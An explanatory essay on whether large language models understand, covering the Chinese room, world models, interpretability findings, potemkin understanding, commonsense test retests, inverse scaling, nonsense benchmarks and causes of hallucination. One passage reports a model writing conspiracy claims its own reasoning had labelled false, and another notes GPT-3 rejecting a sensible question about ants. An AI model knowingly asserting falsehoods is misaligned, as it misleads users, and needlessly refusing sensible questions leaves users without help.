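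The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the book and the ledger, and the whole system may understand Chinese although no part of it does. Chen and colleagues allow for this when they describe distributed systems, such as a model and the person prompting it, in which understanding need not reside in any one member. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and the ledger and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But such a man could say in Chinese where the wallet is while insisting in English that he had no idea. If his Chinese and English abilities share so little information, what he says in English is poor evidence about whether he understands Chinese.

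The remaining argument is mostly an appeal to experience, since nobody in the room seems to have the feeling of understanding Chinese. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) isolates this appeal with Z, an imaginary being who differs from a person only in having no conscious experience. Anyone who denies that Z understands is requiring consciousness for understanding, while those who accept that Z understands can leave consciousness out and study behaviour and structure. Debates about AI often conflate these two ideas of understanding. Larger networks and better probes can supply evidence about structure, but they can't satisfy somebody who requires experience, because there is no accepted way to measure it.

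### Dominoes that test for prime numbers

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, deny that an AI would understand things just by having a model that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't rule out that AI could come to understand things, and they leave consciousness aside.

Their main example, from a 2007 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so a chain of them can carry one signal after another, and chains can split, join and loop. The chains form a network that tests whether a number is prime, or divisible only by 1 and itself. To test 641, the operator places 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. The network tries possible divisors one by one. A signal then runs down a "divisor stretch" if one works, or a "prime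 stretch" if none does.

An observer asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A system that tracks every domino can answer that the domino's neighbours never fell. If asked about the neighbours, it can work backwards through the network to the conclusion that no pattern started by the first domino ever reaches this one. That conclusion is true, but it leaves out the explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

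The difference has practical consequences. Someone who has the explanation knows, without running the dominoes, that the divisor stretch will stay up for 643 because it is prime and fall for 642 because it is even. The same explanation works for a prime-testing computer made of water pipes. The system that tracks dominoes has to simulate the whole network again for each number, and it would need a new model for the pipes.

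Gupta and Pruthi also discuss mathematical proofs. A system that treats a proof as a series of states can check that each step follows from the last, but the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people don't say they understand a proof until they know why the steps come in that order. Until then, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". For example, Don Zagier proved in a single sentence that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13 = 4 + 9, for instance). Many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to see why it works. According to Gupta and Pruthi, tracking its steps doesn't enable a system to pick out the key idea, explain why it was a natural thing to try or outline the strategy.

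Their last case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. It is easy to picture the jumps without knowing why Bohr proposed them. He did so because classical physics couldn't explain why heated elements emit light at a few sharp frequencies instead of a continuous range. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people who don't know what problem the theory was meant to solve don't understand it as a solution. That standard is demanding, since a student who can use Bohr's orbits to calculate the frequencies of hydrogen seems to understand something about the theory even if she has never heard why he proposed it. Text is also a good source of the historical knowledge she lacks.

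An obvious reply is that a world model could represent primality as well as dominoes, and the problem Bohr was trying to solve as well as the electrons in his theory. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure could count against the view that having a world model amounts to understanding, because its defenders could always add another state. The defenders would in effect have put the understanding into the states.

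This is a fair complaint about anyone who adds states after the fact, but a claim about a particular network can be tested. Researchers can predict that the network represents whether a number is divisible by 3, look for that representation with a probe, then alter it and see whether the network's answers change accordingly. The objection therefore applies to a narrow idea of world models, as simulations of objects, and much less to representations that include abstract properties. It does show that accurate simulation is not enough for every kind of understanding. Even the simulator at the top of Mitchell's scale could have the domino tracker's limitation.

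### Kinds and degrees of understanding

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of 480 researchers in language processing. Fifty-one percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 percent disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer doubt that tests designed for people can settle this. In one test they describe, a system reads an argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. Google's language model BERT did almost as well as people. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they changed the questions to remove such clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Very large models may find clues that no human would notice.

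According to Mitchell and Krakauer, people understand the world through compact models of causes. Astronomy progressed this way, from Ptolemy's many circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity. If a machine could do the same work with an enormous number of statistical correlations, that might count as a new form of understanding rather than a failed copy of the human one. They suggest that statistical systems suit problems where records are vast and performance matters most, while human understanding suits problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms. Krakauer was less generous in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand?*, where he compared language models to an abacus, a tool that people shouldn't confuse with understanding. In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, Li, Teng and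 colleagues (2026) agree with the more generous suggestion and think models build their own form of understanding from text.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the vague phrase "a new form of understanding" a more specific meaning. They start from the idea that to understand is to grasp how things connect, then distinguish three tiers of understanding and match each with mechanisms that researchers have found inside networks.

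*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge, so the pattern affects the model's output.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps track of facts that change. The main evidence that neural networks have it is a network trained on Othello moves, which tracks the board position.

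*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it was right on nearly all the sums it hadn't seen. It was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, so 126 steps around the circle ended at the same point as 13. One circle gives 12 and 14 almost as high a score as 13, so the network used five circles with different step sizes, and only the right answer scored well on all of them.

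This is about as close as a network has come to seeing that 641 is prime instead of following the dominoes. But Nanda's network only did addition, and it learned the rule only when training penalised large parameters, which favours simple solutions. That penalty made the difference, rather than more parameters or more examples.

Large models contain what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised phrases to general rules, working at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations that the last two digits are 95 and that the final digit is 5. Sometimes a worse mechanism overrides a better one. Researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles the logic of simple arguments, but mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it, so the model is more likely to reject a valid argument if its premises are implausible.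 In another experiment, removing the parameters that matter only in special cases suppressed recitation and factual recall but largely preserved logical reasoning.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that success on tests doesn't justify trusting a model as we would trust someone who understands, because the same right answer may come from a principle or from many shortcuts. They think people, by contrast, can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. The contrast is probably less sharp than that, since people are also more likely to accept a valid argument when they believe its conclusion. The tiers do let us ask which mechanism produced a particular answer, which has an answer even where "does it understand?" may not. Searle could accept all of these findings and still deny that the model understands.

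### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A mix of mechanisms could also explain why a model sometimes describes a concept perfectly and then misuses it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake with every haiku. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct one. An examiner can then choose a small set of questions, a "keystone", such that any person whose f matches f* on those questions matches it everywhere. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, it can pass the keystone and still have the wrong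 f. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

They used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were right. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing new ones under extra conditions, or editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce the rhyme and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. In a separate test, models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept and later judged whether their own texts were examples. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on each task:

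| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Judging its own texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the failure rates for classifying and judging, so that pure guessing would score 100 percent. Their 55 percent for classification means that a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the doubling for making the rates look bigger, though it also halves the rates for producing and editing, which the study had not doubled. Its more serious criticism is that the study has no human comparison. Students memorise definitions for exams and then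 fail to apply them, so a correct definition is doubtful evidence of understanding even in people. The post's author still expects people to do better than the models.

Some of the errors may also have little to do with the concept. Models had to write their literary examples while obeying rules such as avoiding all adverbs, and could fail because of the rule. For the psychological biases, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists on a Reddit post, and reasonable readers could disagree with it. Models classified these examples less accurately than those from game theory, where concepts have exact definitions. But Mancoridis and colleagues found that adding several correctly classified examples to the keystone only modestly improved how well it predicted whether a model would then use the concept correctly. So a poor choice of keystone is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

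The newest models in the study date from January 2025, so the rates can't be used to estimate those of late 2026. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, give some indication of how the rates might have changed. They misjudged only about 2 percent of their own texts. But R1 made more editing mistakes than V3, the model it was built on, so a model can become more consistent without getting better at applying what it knows.

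### Whether the word matters

Some people would rather drop the question. *The Singleton Fallacy* predicts that as models improve, users will have to treat them as if they had beliefs and intentions, and that asking whether they "truly" understand will become redundant. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Stratos Idreos looks forward to specialised models that help find cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease is. He says they would be useful whether or not that counts as understanding. Harm doesn't depend on understanding either, since a program that empties people's bank accounts does the same damage whether or not it understands money.

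This is right about past results, but people mostly use the word "understanding" to say what they expect to happen next. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that we attribute understanding to one another because it helps us predict behaviour without knowing the mechanics behind it. When a patient says that her doctor understands diabetes, she means, among other things, that the doctor will cope with a case that wasn't in the textbook.

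Tests alone are weak evidence that a model understands a subject. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer questions about it satisfactorily, and acknowledges that any interesting subject has too many questions to ask them all. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, an examiner can be 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than about one in a thousand wrong. But that holds only for questions chosen in the same way, and gives no assurance about other questions, such as those about a new disease or a new kind of fraud. *Understanding Understanding* proposes asking for explanations as well, because a good explanation implicitly answers many similar questions. This usually works with people, but the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could explain a concept correctly and still get the next example wrong.

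Keyon Vafa, who worked on that study, told the Harvard Gazette that researchers need to measure how good a model's world model is before they can improve it. A hospital would need to know whether a network recognises malignant lesions or the rulers beside them, even if it never used the word "understanding". This would matter especially if its own doctors don't put rulers in their photographs.

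## Whether impossible statements disappear as models grow

Believers in scaling predicted that absurd answers would become rare as networks grew, and people can check this without agreeing on what understanding is. Since 2020 critics have published prompts that produce such answers, and other people have tried the same prompts on newer models. Most of the published mistakes went away within a few years, though critics kept finding new ones. It is harder to tell whether size removed the old mistakes, because developers also changed how they trained the models.

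### Trophies, grape juice and a dead cow

In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences to complete. When one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". It placed keys left in a pub near an old mill town "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". It gave "roughly 6-8 drops of beer" as what was left after a water bottle broke and the water came out. Astral Codex Ten recounts that GPT-2 correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens, but gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg.

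GPT-3 followed later that year, with about a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI refused to give Marcus and Davis access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had it, ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 results, from about 80 distinct prompts, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They tried most prompts at two settings, one where GPT-3 always chose the most probable token and one with some randomness.

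In one prompt, somebody pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. They have a cold and can't smell it, but they are very thirsty, so they drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis pointed out that the web is full of recipes that mix the two juices. They had also tried the prompt with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and with randomness turned off, the drinker ended up in hospital each time. GPT-3 seems to have continued a story about poisoning regardless of what was in the glass.

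Another prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway. At the setting without randomness, GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. A table saw is a blade fixed in a workbench, so it can't cut a standing door, and cutting the door wouldn't widen the doorway. At the other setting, GPT-3 answered that the table would have to be taken apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.

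They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had thrown out those that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, handled well. The results show that GPT-3 could make such mistakes, but not how often it made them in ordinary use.

By 2022 users had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some standard tests. Marcus reported that the method failed the first time Davis tried it. Davis wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow would take a few hours and the birth of a new cow nine months, so the cow would be "alive again" in nine months. The steps justified an absurd answer without identifying the question as absurd.

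### What the retests showed

In June 2022 Alexander tried nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and six that the original GPT-3 had failed, on a newer version of GPT-3. Some of the answers changed like this:

| Prompt | Original answer | Answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies and another | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | On a genie in a tower (GPT-2) | In my purse |
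| Drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid | You will get sick of it fast (GPT-2) | You will probably die |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies (GPT-3) | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Take the legs off the table |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" (GPT-3) | At the dry cleaner's |
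| Jack already has a top | "He will get a top" (GPT-3) | "He will like a bottom" |

Alexander gave the newer model between five and seven out of nine on the examples GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the grading is. One answer still described someone from Trenton, New Jersey, as speaking fluent Spanish. He defended this answer because Americans rarely mention that they are fluent in English, so someone who mentions a language probably means another one. When he asked for the *first* language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model gave English.

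He gave the newer model 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that GPT-3 had failed. The half point was for its answer about a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained and who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The model recognised that this was normally inappropriate, but then suggested a way to argue for it.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning 80 of their examples. The success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent, which could easily be chance with so few examples. Some prompts that had worked before no longer did. For example, when asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

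The grading was strict. If somebody in a restaurant had soup but no spoon, for instance, suggesting that they ask for a fork counted as a failure. Other failures were more serious. One prompt described a photograph of Gustav Klimt, Andy Warhol and other artists together, and included the years of Klimt's death (1918) and Warhol's birth (1928). GPT-3 dated the photograph to 1928 or later, but the correct answer was that no such photograph could exist. In another prompt, an astronaut was on the Moon during a solar eclipse on Earth, and the question was what she sees when she looks towards the Earth. GPT-3 described a black disk where the Sun should be, which is the view from the Earth.

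Davis and Marcus agreed that the newer model was much less likely to give ridiculous answers or wander off the subject. Its errors had become subtler. The two retests are compatible because the most bizarre answers became rarer while the total number of errors fell much less.

Neither retest isolates the effect of size. Alexander described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but OpenAI never announced that it was. The company had also trained it further to follow instructions, which alone could have made it less likely to continue a prompt as a strange story. GPT-2 was certainly much smaller, but the 2022 model had both a hundred times as many parameters and the extra training, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

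### The bridge that crossed Egypt

Most of Marcus's prompts had a sensible answer. Douglas Hofstadter, whose book described the domino computer, and his colleague David Bender gave GPT-3 false-premise questions, which assume something untrue or impossible and should be answered by rejecting the assumption. Hofstadter published the answers in The Economist in June 2022, and *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) reprints them. GPT-3 gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. It dated the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt to October 2016, and when they reversed the question, it gave an exact date for Egypt's second journey across the Golden Gate Bridge. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into an infinite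 number of parts.

Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought the model had absorbed a huge amount of text without forming any concepts, and so produced random babble when no text covered the question.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski blamed the way Hofstadter and Bender had asked their questions. He argued that a series of absurd questions invites absurd answers, and that a person might play along too. He gave GPT-3 the questions about the Channel and the bridge, along with a sensible one about the 1992 Olympics, and it again invented a record and a date. When he added an instruction to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, GPT-3 rejected those two and correctly placed the Olympics in Barcelona.

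This refutes the claim that GPT-3 had *no* information about which questions made sense. But the warning also made the task much easier. Suppose some odd combination of words is a hundred times as common in nonsensical questions as in sensible ones. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense, a question with that combination has a 1 percent chance of being nonsense, but if one in three is nonsense, the chance is 98 percent. A model that has been warned can therefore use a superficial clue to reject a nonsensical question confidently and correctly, without understanding anything about bridges or Egypt.

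Sejnowski then asked for explanations, and some were good. GPT-3 rejected the question of how many angels fit on a pin because the question treats angels as physical beings. However, it also rejected "How tall is an ant?", saying that ants vary in size. His prompt included an instruction to reject questions with no clear answer, so GPT-3 was following it, but an ordinary reader would just answer "a few millimetres". A fair test has to include sensible questions that sound odd, because otherwise a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

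Hofstadter had allowed that networks with perception and action might one day recognise absurd questions. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, by 2023 he was no longer confident about the limits of existing networks.

### Old prompts, new models

Once a failure is well known, a later success on the same example may only mean that the developer has seen the example. Marcus relayed a suggestion that OpenAI, which kept its training data secret, might have added his examples to that data. Alexander had tried to guard against this by also giving the newer GPT-3 a similar example of each kind, and he found no sign of cheating.

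*Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a more suspicious case. In early 2022, its author asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answers contradicted one another, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" On March 18, after he made the failure public, he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. OpenAI may have corrected the answer to that particular question. But in late January it had also made instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 the default, and these generally gave more sensible and consistent answers.

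The same doubt came up when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 got all 15 prompts from Alexander's post right. One reader replied that Marcus's examples were almost certainly in the training data by then. Another pointed out that the web pages mostly contained GPT-3's *wrong* answers, so a network that copied them would have repeated the mistakes. Somebody also tried a few reworded versions, and GPT-4 did just as well on those. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that GPT-4 had not merely memorised the answers.

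In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned down Marcus's bet on GPT-4 because he too expected new mistakes. The bet assumed essentially the same architecture with more data. Alexander predicted that particular known flaws would disappear, not that a model would have none.

GPT-4 soon did badly on new questions, such as identifying the third word of a sentence. Readers disagreed about how much this had to do with reasoning, since a language model processes text as tokens, not letters. By February 2025 Marcus was finding mistakes in ChatGPT again. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* objects that he had used the free version and was criticising limitations that better models no longer had.

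### A fox wearing lipstick

Alexander did accept a bet about pictures. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader, Vitor, thought such mistakes came from the lack of an internal world model, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building a general artificial intelligence. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most of them within months.

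Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the two bettors would give the best image generator available five prompts and make ten pictures for each. Besides the fox, the prompts asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Each prompt also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

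| Date | Image generator | Prompts satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to outside graders |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT's GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander first claimed victory after only three months. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted the cat, but the llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. Opinions still differed in late 2024, when *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four of the five prompts. In June 2025 GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had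 won.

The terms were so generous that a generator getting every detail right in only one picture out of ten would have had a 77 percent chance of winning. The early claims are therefore weak evidence, but GPT-4o did far better than the terms required. Vitor's argument that such prompts need something close to general intelligence held up poorly.

Alexander's prediction was only partly right. He had also written that a successor to DALL-E 2 could solve all these problems by being much bigger "but otherwise basically no different". The successor took three years rather than a few months, and it was quite different. DALL-E 2 turned random noise into a picture step by step, whereas GPT-4o produces pictures with the same kind of network it uses for text. The bet therefore supports broad scaling more than narrow scaling.

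GPT-4o also couldn't get everything right when Alexander asked for a fox wearing lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long list after hearing it once. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison posted a picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made from a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. According to Willison (2026), the model added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" that wasn't in the prompt.

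### Tests on which larger models did worse

Small size is not the only cause of absurd answers, because larger models can do worse on some kinds of question. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of superstitions, conspiracy theories or popular misconceptions. When asked which rules all artificial intelligences follow, for example, GPT-3 cited the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. A model with 6 billion parameters was 17 percent less truthful than one of the same family with 125 million.

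The likely reason is that larger networks are better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes. The test exaggerates the effect somewhat, because many of its questions were chosen after the largest GPT-3 got them wrong. Small models also scored higher by being vague, since an answer that asserted nothing counted as true.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes a rare comparison of the same network before and after further training. Straight after pretraining, GPT-4 scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. It scored much better after OpenAI trained it on human ratings of its answers.

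The Inverse Scaling Prize collected other examples by offering money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Ian McKenzie and colleagues describe the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, a model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the proverb better. In another, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bad bet that won or a good bet that lost. Larger models were more likely to judge by the result.

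Several of these trends reversed at larger sizes. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as those in the contest. Performance on six tasks fell with size up to a point and then rose. It improved throughout on one task and kept falling on only four. GPT-4 later got all the questions about bets right. A decline or improvement over a range of sizes is therefore weak evidence about whether there is a permanent limit.

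### Nonsense in technical language

By 2026 a model was unlikely to accept that anybody had carried the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt, so testers needed less obvious nonsense. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 has 100 questions that combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that don't make sense. A question in this style might ask how to adjust a contract's liability clause for the viscosity of its signatures. Arena, a company that compares AI models, explains that three language models grade each answer according to whether it clearly rejects the question, expresses some doubt but goes along with it, or accepts it. These are the percentages of clear rejections for successive models:

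| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12; o3: 26 | GPT-5.4: 48 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 20 | Gemini 3 Pro: 48; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91 |

The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change to late 2025. Until then, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Arena considers OpenAI's and Google's progress slight, although it is a threefold or fourfold increase.

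Size explains only part of the difference between models. Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to do better. But Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, rejected 78 percent of the questions, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, rejected 13 percent, and ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion, rejected 4 percent. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense and that the ability doesn't simply emerge with scale. Models often did worse when they reasoned longer before answering. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, so they put the extra effort into constructing an answer, much as GPT-3 did with Sally's cow.

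Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* objects that the benchmark's scoring mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a habit of refusing to engage. A model that notices the problem but tries to guess what the user meant gets no credit for a clear rejection. This is a good objection, and it could explain part of the difference between companies. Orbis also reports that a model's score correlates almost perfectly with how often it agrees with the top scorers. That is less telling, because a model that agrees with one that rejects 91 percent of the questions must itself reject most of them. The scores also call for caution because one of the three graders was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer, and the graders agreed only about 80 percent of the time.

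### Walking to the car wash

Early in 2026, a question with no technical language spread online, asking whether someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash should walk or drive there to get their car washed. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 of the 53 models chose walking on a single try. One model's answer, quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, was that starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer than walking.

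The tester, posting as felix089 in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, then asked each model ten times. Only five were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about as often as the 10,000 people Opper also asked, 71.5 percent of whom chose to drive. People therefore make the same mistake, though most models made it much more often.

chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, explains it as a competition between two cues. In most text, a short distance goes with walking, and the need to bring the car has to outweigh that association. The proverb about absence sets the same kind of trap. When one user told two small Claude models that the dirty car was parked in the driveway, both got the question right, although they had failed all ten of Opper's runs. So they could use the fact that the car had to move, but they didn't do so unless the prompt drew attention to it.

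Size made no visible difference within model families. According to AI-Radar's *Test di ragionamento i modelli AI falliscono sul lavaggio auto*, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both chose walking, as did the small, medium and large versions of Mistral. Newer models did better in some families. The only Google models to choose driving were from the Gemini 3 generation, and the only Anthropic model to do so was Claude Opus 4.6. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 12 chose driving and 22 chose walking.

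OpenAI's GPT-5 was usually right, but its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were wrong in all ten runs. Davis and Marcus had warned of such regressions in 2022, after the question about the frogs. They wrote that developers improve their models on average, on whatever measure they care about, but that nothing in the method guarantees that the next version will still solve a problem the last one solved.

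## Whether a false statement shows a false picture of the world

A model may produce a false statement because it represents the world wrongly, because it lacks a fact and guesses, or because a falsehood fits the text it is continuing. Critics often treat a model's mistakes as evidence of how it represents the world. Researchers use "hallucination" for any false statement that a model presents as fact, so a count of hallucinations does not distinguish between ignorance, error and bluffing.

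### Four causes

A model may make a false statement about a fact it never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A network that had stored a wrong date would probably have repeated it, so the variation suggests that DeepSeek-V3 had stored none.

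A model may make a false statement because it learned the fact wrongly, as with the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. This cause best fits the phrase "a false picture of the world", although a network can repeat a popular mistake and still represent the truth internally.

A model may have information that would have prevented a false statement, such as the right answer or a sign that it is unsure, and still guess because its training rewarded guessing.

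Lastly, the model may be continuing a text in which a falsehood is likely, such as a story or a role it has been given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one network with two levels of safeguards, gives an example. Testers used 904 prompts to press Mythos 5.1 to contradict its own stated beliefs. When the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) called for conspiracy theories, the model sometimes wrote that the Moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning had already labelled these claims false and "low-harm", so the output does not show that the network misrepresents the history of space travel.

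### From recognising truths to producing them

Even a network trained only on true statements would produce some false ones. Kalai's team proves this by showing that a model must produce false statements if it can't tell them from true ones.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. The proof turns the language model into a judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Half the statements it has to judge are true ones from the training distribution and half are picked at random from E. If err_iiv is the share it misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, then

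err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution.

The formula holds because both kinds of misjudgement lead the model to generate false statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives it very little probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so the missing probability must be on other statements. In a calibrated model it can't be on the accepted statements, and the rejected true ones are too few to hold much of it, so most of it is on false statements. The factor of two appears because true and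 false statements each make up half of the test.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the model could reduce its loss just by raising or lowering the probability of all the accepted statements together, and training would normally make such a simple improvement.

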